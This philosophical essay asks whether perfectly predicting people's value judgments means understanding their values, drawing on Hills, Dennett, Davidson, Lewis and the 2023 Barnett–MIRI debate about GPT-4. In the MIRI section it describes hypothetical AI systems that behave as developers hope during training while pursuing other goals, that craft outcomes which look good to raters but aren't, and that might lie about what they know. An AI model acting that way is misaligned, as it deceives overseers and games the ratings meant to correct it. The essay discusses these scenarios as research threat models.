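# Would predicting human value judgments amount to understanding human values?

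## What it means to predict a value judgment and to understand a value

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from evidence, chiefly what they do and say, so that nobody has to write the values down. Most of this evidence consists of value judgments, meaning anything a person says, chooses or endorses about what is good, right or worth having. With enough evidence, a system might predict these judgments without error. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it would then know what people value.

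Most of that disagreement predates the technology. In the second half of the twentieth century, the philosophers W. V. Quine, Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings without knowing any of them at the start. Since about 2000, computer scientists have worked on a related formal problem: how to use an algorithm to find goals that would explain observed behaviour.

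### Mara and the predictor

Mara says quitting smoking matters more to her than anything else, but she buys a pack every evening. Sometimes, usually while holding a cigarette, she says she enjoys smoking. Suppose we have a predictor, a system that takes a situation and outputs the value judgment a given person or group would make in it. It correctly forecasts every purchase and remark Mara will make, including next year's.

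The predictor has a lot of information about Mara, but it is less clear what that information shows about her values. She may want to quit but give in to a craving each evening. She may like smoking and talk about quitting because her friends expect it of her. Or she may care about both smoking and quitting and never have settled the conflict. Each of these is a value attribution, a claim that a particular person has particular values, and each fits her purchases and remarks. The choice between them matters in practice because a friend who believed in the craving might hide her cigarettes, while a friend who believed that she liked smoking would leave her alone. More remarks might help to decide between them. If Mara told her sister in confidence that the talk of quitting was for show, the craving explanation would seem less likely, though she might be making an excuse.

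The case adapts an example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), in which Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. They point out that a model could predict that person well and still fail to identify what the person values. Their description tells us what the smoker values because it includes the wish and the regret, whereas Mara's observers have only what she does and says.

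### What "human values" may name

A value, roughly, is what a person in fact cares about or has reason to care about. A good part of the dispute is about which of these it is, and the technical literature has done little to clarify the question. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Most never define values and use "preferences" instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise, but they also object to substituting preferences, because they think people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. On their view, ranking "quit" above "smoke" would leave out what Mara means by mattering.

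People use the term "human values" for at least four different things. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the political philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes most of them in a longer list of targets that designers might set for an AI system.

One is what people choose, which economists call revealed preference. By this measure Mara values her evening cigarettes, whatever she says about quitting. Choices are easy to observe. But people choose things that harm them, as Gabriel notes, out of ignorance or addiction among other causes, and people with few opportunities may want less because they have adapted to having little. Observed choices also cover only the options people have had. Nobody has offered Mara a painless way to lose the craving, and whether she would take it seems to reveal more about what she values than another year of cigarette purchases would.

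We could also consider what people say they value. Mara's record contains both a ranking, with quitting first, and a report of enjoyment. These are consistent, since a person can enjoy something and still want to be rid of it. But somebody has to decide how much weight to give each remark, because the remarks alone do not determine this.

"Values" may also mean what a person would endorse on reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Philosophers disagree about which conditions make an endorsement count. Gabriel raises two difficulties for most versions of this idea. First, an observer who wants to identify these preferences has to correct the ones people actually show, so observation alone is not enough. Second, if David Hume was right that reason and information are compatible with any goal, a perfectly informed Mara might keep smoking.

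Finally, "value" may mean what is in fact good for a person. Smoking damages Mara's lungs whatever she chooses, says or would endorse. Some philosophers hold that a person's good is getting what she desires, in which case it still depends on her attitudes. Most accounts also include things like health, education and friendship, which an outsider can assess to some extent without asking her.

A perfect predictor, by definition, predicts Mara's choices and statements. It may also predict what she would endorse on reflection, if it can take a hypothetical situation as input and output her judgment in it, but someone must first decide which hypothetical situation is the right one. It outputs only her opinion of what is good for her. As Gabriel points out, no one can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken.

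### Three readings of "understand"

The word "understand" is nearly as vague as "values". In its weakest sense, understanding someone's value judgments means being able to predict them, which settles the question about Mara by definition. Few people mean only this, but prediction is a fair test for many everyday purposes. We tend to credit a friend with understanding us when she correctly guesses our judgments.

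#### Grasping why

On a richer reading, understanding a value requires grasping why people make the judgments they do. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham who has written on the subject with researchers from Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A system performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, but it is competent only if it produces them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. "You can perform well but not understand," May told the UAB Reporter (2026), and in his view a system that predicts judgments without responding to the relevant reasons lacks competence. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises an argument by Haas and colleagues, who use the term "facsimile problem" for the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

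It is harder to define what it means to grasp reasons. The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential answer in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in later work. Hills was interested in a puzzle about testimony. If a reliable friend tells you that eating meat is wrong without giving a reason, you may come to know that it is wrong, yet many people feel that you should have made up your own mind. According to Hills, you lack moral understanding, which she takes to be a set of abilities.

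Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason why it is true. Someone who understands why *p*, as Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, sets it out, judges that *p* and that *q* is why, and in suitable circumstances can do six things at least to some extent:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. put the explanation in her own words;
3. get from *q* to the conclusion that *p*;
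4. get from a similar reason *q′* to the similar conclusion *p′*;
5. supply *q* as the explanation when given *p*;
6. supply *q′* when given *p′*.

Someone who understands why giving to charity is good can explain that it helps people in great need, and can also work out what to think if the charity turns out to be inefficient. Understanding why is factive, meaning that nobody can understand why *p* if *p* is false. It also differs from knowledge, and a person can have either without the other. A man whose seriously ill friend asks for help to die may come to know what to do by consulting a priest he rightly trusts, without any idea of the reasons. A reader who learns of Pol Pot's mass killings from an otherwise unreliable textbook may understand why Pol Pot was evil, though in Hills's view the reader's judgment is not knowledge because its source is so unreliable.

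Hills's account concerns why a moral claim is true, but an observer of Mara first wants to know why she makes her judgment. To apply the account to her, we have to replace *p* with "Mara judges that quitting matters most" and *q* with whatever leads her to judge this, perhaps fear for her health. An observer who understood why she makes that judgment could work out what she would think of nicotine patches, or of a cigarette that did no harm.

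The predictor does rather well by this standard. It gets the new cases right, since by hypothesis it gets every case right. It even outputs explanations, because Mara's remarks include her answers when asked why. But these are *Mara's* explanations. If she is wrong about her own motives, the predictor will reproduce her error word for word, and its accuracy will not be evidence that it has identified the actual *q*.

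One objection to Hills is that a person could have all six abilities and still fail to understand something basic. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, imagines a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a much-needed drug and raise its price. The manager can explain impeccably why this would be wrong: nobody could justify it to the patients who could no longer afford the drug. But he does not treat its wrongness as a reason against doing it, concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and goes ahead. In Dishaw's view, he does not understand how the wrongness of the act bears on what to do, and being able to explain what makes a moral claim true does not include that understanding.

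A defender of Hills can answer that the manager understands perfectly but has bad motives. Dishaw replies by changing the case. In the new version, the manager concludes that he should *not* raise the price, but raises it anyway because the profit is too tempting. Unlike the original manager, he has drawn the right conclusion and failed to act on it. The contrast seems right, and it makes Hills's list look incomplete, though it gives no reason to drop any item. Both managers raise the price but differ in what they think they should do, and an observer of Mara would likewise want to know whether, at the counter, she thinks she should be buying the pack.

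#### Telling mistakes from values

The most demanding reading of "understand" requires an observer to tell which of a person's judgments express her values and which are slips, biases or failures of will. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this as separating the "good" part of human decisions from the "bad" part, and connects it with the difficulty of getting a system to act better than the human it learns from. A machine that copied Mara's decisions exactly would buy the pack. To make better decisions for her, it would need a way to tell whether buying the pack is a mistake by her own standards or what she wants.

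Evans and colleagues give a simple example of how predicting a value judgment can differ from understanding a value. They modeled an agent who discounts the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* days away is worth, in the simplest version, 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. This agent takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to the agent now. If the same two sums are 30 and 31 days away, the agent prefers the $110 (worth about $3.44 now, against $3.23), but switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives. Mara seems to follow the same pattern. At breakfast, when the evening's cigarette is far away, she prefers to quit, but at the shop she no longer does.

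The researchers then gave their algorithm three short episodes in which an agent ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that ignores this kind of inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The model that allows for it assigned a probability of only 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, with temptation accounting for the doughnut shop visits. That probability rises if one assumes from the start that the agent rarely acts at random.

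People reason in much the same way. In a related experiment, 120 participants saw the agent go to the café twice and then take a detour that ended in doughnuts. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the detour. The model without temptation had to treat one of the three episodes as noise, so it made vaguer predictions about future choices. But the example doesn't show what happens when two accounts predict equally well, because here the better account of the agent's preferences was also the better predictor.

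### Knowing and caring

Someone can know what Mara values and not care about it, or even use that knowledge against her. Suppose a shopkeeper has worked out that she sincerely wants to quit and that her resolve is weakest at about seven. He could discount her brand at half past six. He would be a bad friend to her, but he would still know what she values. Dishaw's objection doesn't refute this. Grasping what follows from the wrongness of an act may well require treating that wrongness as a reason, but the shopkeeper can know that Mara wants to quit without treating her wish as a reason for anything he does.

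A 2023 dispute over the language model GPT-4 involved the same distinction. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* paraphrases researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced AI, as replying that they had always worried about whether an AI would care about human values, and that a model may understand those values without caring about them. Whether a machine that knew our values would act on them is an important question, but it is separate from the question about Mara's predictor, which concerns knowing.

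### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

If several accounts of Mara's values fit everything she does and says, two different explanations are possible, and they are easy to confuse.

Underdetermination means that the evidence fits several incompatible attributions, whether or not one of them is true. The surviving records of Julius Caesar are consistent with any blood type, though he had one.

Indeterminacy means that several attributions fit, and no fact makes one of them the true one. For example, Shakespeare's play is consistent with Hamlet having any blood type, and no fact about Hamlet beyond the play could give him a particular one.

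This difference determines what a perfect predictor could miss. Suppose the craving story and the enjoyment story both fit everything Mara does and everything she would do in other circumstances. If she is like Caesar, one of the stories is false, and a system that predicts her perfectly may still miss what she values. If she is like Hamlet, the system has missed nothing, and an observer who insists that deep down she wants to quit is making a claim that the facts about her don't support.

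Technical work on value learning mostly establishes the weaker claim. Formal models often represent what an agent wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Gabriel cites a difficulty that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named "degeneracy" in 2000, which is that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions. This makes it hard to infer what people want from their behaviour, and perhaps impossible without contestable assumptions about how rational they are, but it leaves open whether one function in the set is Mara's.

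## The case that accurate prediction is enough

Different accounts of a person's values can fit the same behavior, but that would matter less if nobody had to choose between them. A friend who always knows how Mara will react to a suggestion can mostly treat her well without a theory of her cravings, and a machine might do the same for people in general. This is a practical reason to be content with prediction. Some philosophers would go further and say the friend has nothing left to learn about Mara's values, because a person's values are patterns in what she does and would do.

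### GPT-4 as a "human value function"

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made the practical case in October 2023, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, gave reasonable answers to everyday moral questions and usually did what its users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett took this as evidence about a problem that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had expected to be hard.

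They called the problem of specifying which outcomes are valuable for an advanced AI system value identification or value specification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated it with a genie in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). You wish for your mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. The wish didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt, among many other things. Yudkowsky granted that some finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make", but a finite message can still be very long. His colleague Nate Soares raised a similar worry in *The Value Learning Problem*. A superintelligent machine would act as programmed, he wrote, but "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor."

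A "human value function" takes an outcome and returns roughly the verdict an ordinary person would give. Barnett argued that by 2023 anyone could get most of the way to one by describing an outcome to a language model and asking how good it is. He considered such a function adequate if it was about as good as human judgment, and he thought GPT-4 was close, at least for outcomes that can be described in text. Another participant asked whether he meant to train an AI agent on these answers, assuming that someone had solved the separate problem of getting the agent to pursue what its training rewards. Barnett said this was basically his proposal, and he put the chance that the general strategy would work to his satisfaction above 50%.

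He was careful not to say that MIRI had expected AI systems to remain ignorant of human values. His claim depended on the difference between a system that merely understands our values and a function that specifies them. We may be unable to get the information out of a system that understands our values, since it might lie to us or stay silent. With a function that specifies them, we can put in any outcome and read off its value.

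This reverses the usual ranking, in which understanding is harder to achieve than prediction. In Barnett's view, a system could understand our values without being useful to us, and what mattered was a prediction we could read.

If the function works as Barnett hoped, its answer to whether Mara's sister should hide the cigarettes will be about the same as a sensible acquaintance's, which is good enough for many purposes. But sensible acquaintances disagree about whether Mara has a craving or simply likes smoking, and a function that matches their judgment can't settle that disagreement. Barnett set the standard at the human level and never said that it would.

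Participants in the exchange also disagreed about what such a function is worth. One summarised Barnett as saying that a very short program ("call GPT and ask it what's good") could now replace the long description Yudkowsky had in mind, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves anything. Someone else thought this was a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context of the decision, whereas engineers could build a language model into the system that makes the decision. Both programs are short because they point to something that already contains the answers. Whether that is progress depends on how good the answers are and what we want to do with them.

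### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because the system has to prefer what humans wish for, and being able to predict those wishes does not make it prefer them. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need bearings, but friction in them was never the main obstacle to building it.

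Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why he expected that a system could have accurate beliefs without having the preferences its developers intended. He argued that reality "bites back" against false beliefs, since a reasoning defect that causes errors in economics will probably cause errors in chemistry too, but that nothing similar corrects a system's preferences. For example, developers might want an AI system to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe but accidentally produce one that wants to compute digits of pi. If the system believes that making diamonds will serve its own goal for now, it will behave as the developers hoped, and training will never expose the difference. One critic answered that developers can supply the missing correction themselves. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, the system is penalised as much for mistakes about conduct as for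 mistakes about facts. This works for differences that affect conduct during training, which the difference in Bensinger's example does not.

These replies are mostly about caring, which Barnett had set aside from the start. Yudkowsky and Bensinger conceded a good deal on whether prediction gives us knowledge of human values. They expected a sufficiently intelligent system to predict human value judgments accurately, so they saw little reason for hope when an early version of that ability arrived.

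Soares replied that the hard part of specifying values had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not answering questions like what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Optimising here means searching the possible outcomes for the one that scores highest. A function can match people's judgments on nearly everything they ask about and still be dangerous to optimise.

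Suppose a value function makes an error on one plan in a million, giving a terrible plan the highest possible rating. A person who asks about a thousand plans has about a 0.1% chance of coming across such an error. A machine that compares a billion plans and picks the top-rated one will come across about a thousand of them, all at the top of its list.

Soares also recalled an older example of Yudkowsky's. An AI system considers two hypotheses about its goal: that it should produce what people value, or that it should produce what they approve of when asked. It can test which one its training rewards by constructing an outcome that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. They rate it highly, so its training rewards approval. A perfect predictor of their ratings would predict this high rating, even though the outcome isn't what they value. So if values are anything other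 than the judgments people would make on being shown an outcome, a "human value function" built from those judgments will be wrong about some outcomes, even if it reproduces the judgments exactly.

Barnett answered that MIRI was asking for too much. He thought ordinary people can pick out what is worth pursuing, and that GPT-4 could do so almost as well. Soares replied that ordinary people can't do this, at least not directly and in a form that a superintelligent machine could safely optimise, though he didn't dispute the comparison with GPT-4. He thought careful people might do it indirectly, by telling the machine to find out what humans would judge worthwhile after proper thought. But if the machine relied on a language model's representation of human thought instead, Soares expected small flaws in that representation to lead to large differences in the result.

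Barnett had a fair point about the examples, because throwing someone's mother out of a building is an obvious moral error that any ordinary adult would have avoided. He also quoted Yudkowsky as saying that by the difficulty of alignment he meant how hard it is to get an AI system not to kill everyone, and that he was not asking for perfect goals. This makes it harder to dismiss human-level judgment as far below the required standard. But it does not answer the worry about optimisation, because even a modest goal can go wrong when a machine searches hard enough for the highest score.

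### Two meanings of "human values"

After reading the whole exchange, one commenter concluded that the two sides disagreed partly because they meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked about their values and what they would do in various situations. The MIRI researchers meant the output of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. You can get the first from GPT-4 or a random passer-by. To get the second, a system would have to deliberate and come up with new moral concepts, which the commenter thought was about as hard as making original scientific discoveries and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also doubted that the second meaning was coherent.

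The diagnosis seems largely right. Yudkowsky wrote in *Magical Categories* (2008) that "we ourselves haven't imagined most of the borderline cases" and would need full moral argument to settle them. On that view, existing judgments cannot give a complete account of what is good, because people have not yet made many of the judgments that matter.

Barnett accepted part of this. He said that a machine meant to run the world on its own authority might need humanity's extrapolated volition, but that Yudkowsky himself had advised against building one first. MIRI recommended starting with a system for a limited task. To cure cancer without killing the patients, such a system needs a description of that task and of the side effects people would object to. MIRI's writings treated this as simpler than a description of everything valuable, though still hard. An ordinary person's level of accuracy might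 be enough here, and Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress towards it.

This seems to be the strongest version of the practical case. It requires only that, for a bounded job, we seldom need to know whether a perfect predictor of Mara's judgments knows what she values. A system that books her medical appointments has to predict which times she will accept and which questions she will find intrusive, but it doesn't have to decide whether she really wants to quit. A system whose job is to help her live as she wants does have to decide that, which suggests that the practical case weakens as the task gets closer to a person's values.

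### The dispute since 2023

The debate ended without agreement. About a year later, Barnett wrote that he stood by the content of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* but regretted its careless wording, which had led people to think he was accusing MIRI of expecting machines that couldn't understand English. He restated his main point without the history. Around 2015, he said, many people expected a general AI system to take a subtly mistaken goal and pursue it to a literal extreme, but current language models usually don't behave like that. One reviewer called the original post extremely important but thought the discussion had essentially failed to make progress. Another thought nearly everyone had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 about how hard it would be to extract approximate human values, and that some had forgotten doing so.

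OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with much more capable models, and researchers have measured how closely such models match people's moral judgments. Few of the people who worry most about alignment took this as a reason to stop worrying. In the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, one commenter repeated MIRI's point that the hard part is making a system adopt our values as its goals. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the safety researcher Steven Byrnes based his pessimism on future AI, which he expected to be of a different type from present models and "egregiously misaligned" unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough.

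*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, yet are reliable enough for real use, even on unfamiliar images. Perhaps a system's motivations could also be strange but safe enough. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares are, but it agrees with them that the prospect of needing to try it with machines smarter than people is alarming.

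The vocabulary is also still a problem. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* advises against the term, though a commenter there defended such terms as deliberately underdefined placeholders for something nobody can yet describe well. Placeholders are a reasonable way to start an inquiry, but they make it hard to say whether anyone has specified what they stand for.

### Values as patterns in behaviour

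Barnett needed prediction only to be good enough for a purpose, but the philosophical case depends on the stronger claim that a person's values include nothing beyond what a complete prediction would cover. The best-known source for such a view is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, although he wrote mainly about belief and desire and did not claim that every perfect predictor understands the people it predicts.

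In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as its maker intended, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You ask what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it could observe, and what it ought to want, given its needs and purposes. Then you predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs. If Mara knows that the shop shuts at eight and wants a cigarette tonight, you expect her to leave the house before eight.

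Most people would agree that this strategy works. Dennett's controversial claim was that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in great detail. On his view, Mara wants a cigarette if attributing that desire to her makes sense of what she does across a wide enough range of circumstances. An interpreter does not also have to find a sentence in her brain reading "I want a cigarette".

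One objection is that this turns desires into useful fictions. Dennett replied in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it piece by piece. He illustrated this with printed grids of dots. Suppose a grid of 900 black and white dots forms regular vertical bars, except for nine dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule for the bars and then the positions of the nine exceptions, at about ten bits each, takes roughly 90 bits plus the rule. The bars are a real pattern even though the grid does not follow it perfectly. If half of the dots are flipped at random, the rule saves nothing and the pattern is gone.

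On this view, "Mara wants to quit but has a craving" is a bit like the rule for the bars. It summarises thousands of purchases, remarks and regrets, with some exceptions, and would do so even if nobody had thought of it. This makes her desires as objective as the bars. It also means that they consist entirely in what she does and would do, all of which a perfect predictor could predict.

### The argument from complete dispositions

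A disposition is a fact about what something would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Mara may be disposed to accept a cure for her craving even if nobody ever offers one. The predictor in her story forecast only what she will in fact do and say. Suppose we now extend it to every situation she could be in, including the ones where she has perfect information, speaks in complete confidence or has thought about smoking for ten years. The argument then runs as follows:

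1. What Mara would do, say and endorse in every possible situation fixes what she values. Nobody could match her in all of this and have different values. (This is the disputed premise.)
2. The extended predictor gives us what she would do, say and endorse in every possible situation.
3. If a set of facts fixes what a person values, then someone who has the whole set is missing no independent fact about her values.
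4. So someone who has the predictor is missing no independent fact about what Mara values.

Trying to deny premise 1 shows its appeal. Imagine that Mara has a double, Nora, who would do and say the same things as Mara in every situation. Both would take a painless cure for the craving if a stranger offered one in private, and both would be glad afterwards and give the same reasons. Now suppose that Mara wants to quit and Nora doesn't. It is hard to see what the difference could be. Nora could not report it, since she would say what Mara says, and no friend or doctor could ever have a reason to treat them differently.

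The extended list also resolves some of the doubts that a record of actual behaviour leaves open. Much of the apparent underdetermination may come from considering too few situations. Craving and enjoyment could both explain the same purchases, but they would plausibly lead to different choices about the cure. If Mara talks about quitting only to please her friends, she will probably turn the cure down when nobody can find out.

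However, each new choice is one more piece of behaviour, and an interpreter still has to decide whether it expresses what Mara wants or a mistake about what she wants. A mathematical result about planners and reward functions suggests that even a complete record of behaviour wouldn't remove this difficulty. Under premise 1, a person's values are some function of her dispositions, but the premise doesn't specify which function. A critic can deny that any such function exists, in which case Mara and Nora could have different values after all. Or the critic can grant that it exists and ask how anyone could find it without already assuming something about what people value.

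Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objection to replacing values with preferences also applies to premise 1, but how strongly depends on how much the list contains. If the list records only which option Mara would pick from any set, the objection is serious, because two people can rank every option alike and care about different things. One might put quitting first out of fear for her health, and the other out of loyalty to a promise. The objection is less serious against the full list that premise 1 allows, which includes everything Mara would say when asked to explain herself and how she would react if her health were safe or if the person she had promised released her.

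The premise is most plausible if "values" means what Mara cares about. It also holds if "values" means what she would endorse on reflection, once someone has chosen the conditions for that reflection. But on most accounts, it seems false if "values" means what is actually good for her.

Premise 2 is true of the imaginary predictor because we stipulated it, but a track record alone could not establish it for any real system. *Magical Categories* retells a story, which Yudkowsky could never trace to an original source, about US Army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees without tanks. The network classified all 100 correctly. In the usual ending, the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Whether or not it happened, the story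 shows how a system can be right about every case anyone has checked and wrong about the next one. A system that had predicted Mara's judgments perfectly for years could still be wrong about her judgment when someone finally offered her the cure.

Even if all the premises are true, they show only that the predictor leaves out no independent fact about Mara's values. It does not follow that anyone who has the predictor knows what those values are. Similarly, Euclid's axioms fix the theorems of his geometry, but a student who has memorised the axioms may not know Pythagoras' theorem.

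Dennett made much the same point in *True Believers*, where he imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles. An Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to bring a bottle of wine when he comes home with his boss. The Earthling predicts that a car will pull up within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can make the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett thought that the Martians would be missing something objective, the pattern that the intentional stance picks out. A Martian could predict Mara's visits to the shop to the second and have no idea that she was buying something she wanted, let alone that she might wish she didn't want it.

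## How beliefs and desires are inferred from behaviour

We use what Mara wants and what she knows about the shop's hours to predict that she will leave the house before eight. A stranger who saw her walk to the shop would have to infer her wants from the walk, which is consistent with many of them. She may want cigarettes and believe that the shop sells them, or she may want milk. She may even want to avoid cigarettes and believe, wrongly, that this shop has stopped selling them.

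People's actions depend on both their beliefs and their desires. Davidson argued in the 1960s that we explain an action by pairing the two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone flips a switch because he wants the light on and believes that the switch turns it on. If we already know the belief, we can use the action to learn about the desire, and vice versa. If we know neither, many different pairs could explain the action. Asking the person helps only if we also know what their words mean.

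Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a person believes, desires and means by their words, using evidence that can be gathered without already knowing any of these. Davidson named the problem in 1973 and Lewis replied a year later. Both thought an interpreter could solve it only by assuming that the person is more or less rational, but they disagreed about what evidence the interpreter may use and where to begin.

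### What the interpreter knows and what he is looking for

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter getting to know a man called Karl from scratch. The interpreter starts with every physical fact about Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, his physical history, and how all of this would have gone in other circumstances. From these facts, the interpreter must work out what Karl believes and desires, how strongly and when, and also what Karl's sentences mean. The interpreter must express the beliefs and desires both in his own language and in Karl's.

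Nobody could do this, and Lewis wasn't proposing that anyone try. He asked "how do the facts determine these facts?" and presupposed that two Karls who were physically exactly alike could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. He used the all-knowing interpreter to ask what makes a claim about someone's desires true, and the interpreter can serve that purpose even though he is as imaginary as a perfect predictor.

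Davidson allowed his interpreter much less evidence than Lewis did. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson started from behaviour alone, as Quine had when he asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language (and denied that there was only one correct translation). Lewis's interpreter may also use facts about what happens inside Karl's head. Mara's predictor, if extended to every situation she could be in, would supply more or less everything Davidson's interpreter may use, but only part of what Lewis's may use. Chalmers adds that the inner facts are much easier to get for an AI system, since its developers can record nearly everything it computes.

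### Davidson's route through sentences

Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, held that we cannot analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two. He therefore needed evidence that an interpreter could collect before he knew any of them, and he chose preferences between sentences. Suppose the interpreter meets Karla, who speaks a language he has never heard. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, reconstruct the procedure, it has four steps:

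1. The interpreter presents Karla with pairs of sentences in her own language and observes which of the two she would rather have true. He doesn't know what either sentence means.
2. From the pattern of her preferences he identifies a connective that means "not both X and Y", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. He can build "not", "and" and "or" out of it. "Not both X and X", for instance, amounts to "not X".
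3. Now that he knows how her sentences are logically related, he uses decision theory to calculate how strongly she believes each one and how much she wants it to be true.
4. He treats the sentences she believes strongly as the ones she holds true, and gives her words meanings on which most of those sentences are true. This last rule is a form of charity.

If Karla holds "Es regnet" true mostly when rain is falling, the interpreter will probably conclude that it means that it is raining.

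In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) based the decision theory in the third step on the work of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey, and added a theory of meaning to it. Ramsey had shown how to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her choices between bets. But somebody has to describe a bet to Karla in words she understands, and an interpreter who could do that would already know her language. Jeffrey's theory starts from preferences between propositions instead of choices between bets, and Davidson replaced the propositions with sentences.

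The first step is harder than it looks. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how the interpreter could tell whether Karla picks a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. If Mara picked a sentence meaning "I will have quit by spring", she might be making a forecast or expressing a hope. They set this problem aside, but it seems too serious to settle by stipulation, because a preference is already an attitude with content, and the interpreter was supposed to begin without knowing any such attitudes.

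Still, the procedure shows how little we learn from a forecast of someone's words alone. Mara's predictor can output "quitting matters more to me than anything else" exactly when she would say it. But Davidson's interpreter at first hears only a string of sounds, and he has to work out what the sentence means and what she wants at the same time.

### Lewis's route through actions

Lewis preferred to leave language until later. His interpreter first works out Karl's beliefs and desires from everything he does and all the evidence he has had, treating speech like any other behaviour. The main rule at this stage is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make it good for it to go up then.

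Lewis's interpreter then uses the beliefs and desires he has already found to work out what words mean. Suppose that people around Karl sometimes shout "Ionlay!" The interpreter may take it to mean that a lion is present if Karl wants to avoid shouting it unless there is a lion, believes that the others want the same, and comes to believe there is a lion when he hears it. Lewis complained that Davidson's early method put too much weight on language and too little on what people's other behaviour reveals about their beliefs. An interpreter who followed Lewis would use Mara's purchases to work out what she wants before working out what her remarks about quitting mean.

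In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) corrected his earlier account, which had considered Karl in isolation. He now thought that the interpreter should find the best scheme for people of Karl's kind and then apply it to Karl. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In a normal calculator of that model, a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what the state does. In a defective one, the same state may do something different, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that normally works as a desire for fame in human beings, even if nothing in his own behaviour would lead us to think so.

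This is a problem for the argument from complete dispositions, which assumed that anyone who matched Mara in everything she would do, say and endorse would share her values. On Lewis's corrected view, Mara's double Nora could match her and still have different values. Nora might be in the inner state that works as a desire to smoke in nearly everyone else, while some quirk of her brain makes her behave exactly like Mara. Lewis insisted that such cases must be rare, so behaviour is still good evidence about most people's inner states. But those states cause the behaviour, and a perfect forecast of the behaviour could leave them out.

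### The principle of fit

In 1983, Lewis precisely stated the rule that connects attitudes to actions. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, regards the 1983 version as a better guide to Lewis's theory than the 1974 paper.

Let *P* be a probability function over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. It represents how the person is disposed to form beliefs, starting from before she has any evidence. Let *U* give each world a number for how much she values it. When she receives evidence *e*, her probabilities become *P*(*w* | *e*), the probability of each world *w* given *e*. The expected value of an act *b* is then an average of *U*, weighted by how probable each world is if she does *b*:

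EU(*b* | *e*) = Σ *P*(*w* | *e*, *b*) × *U*(*w*)

*P* and *U* fit a person if, whatever evidence she received, she would then do something with at least as high an expected value as any alternative.

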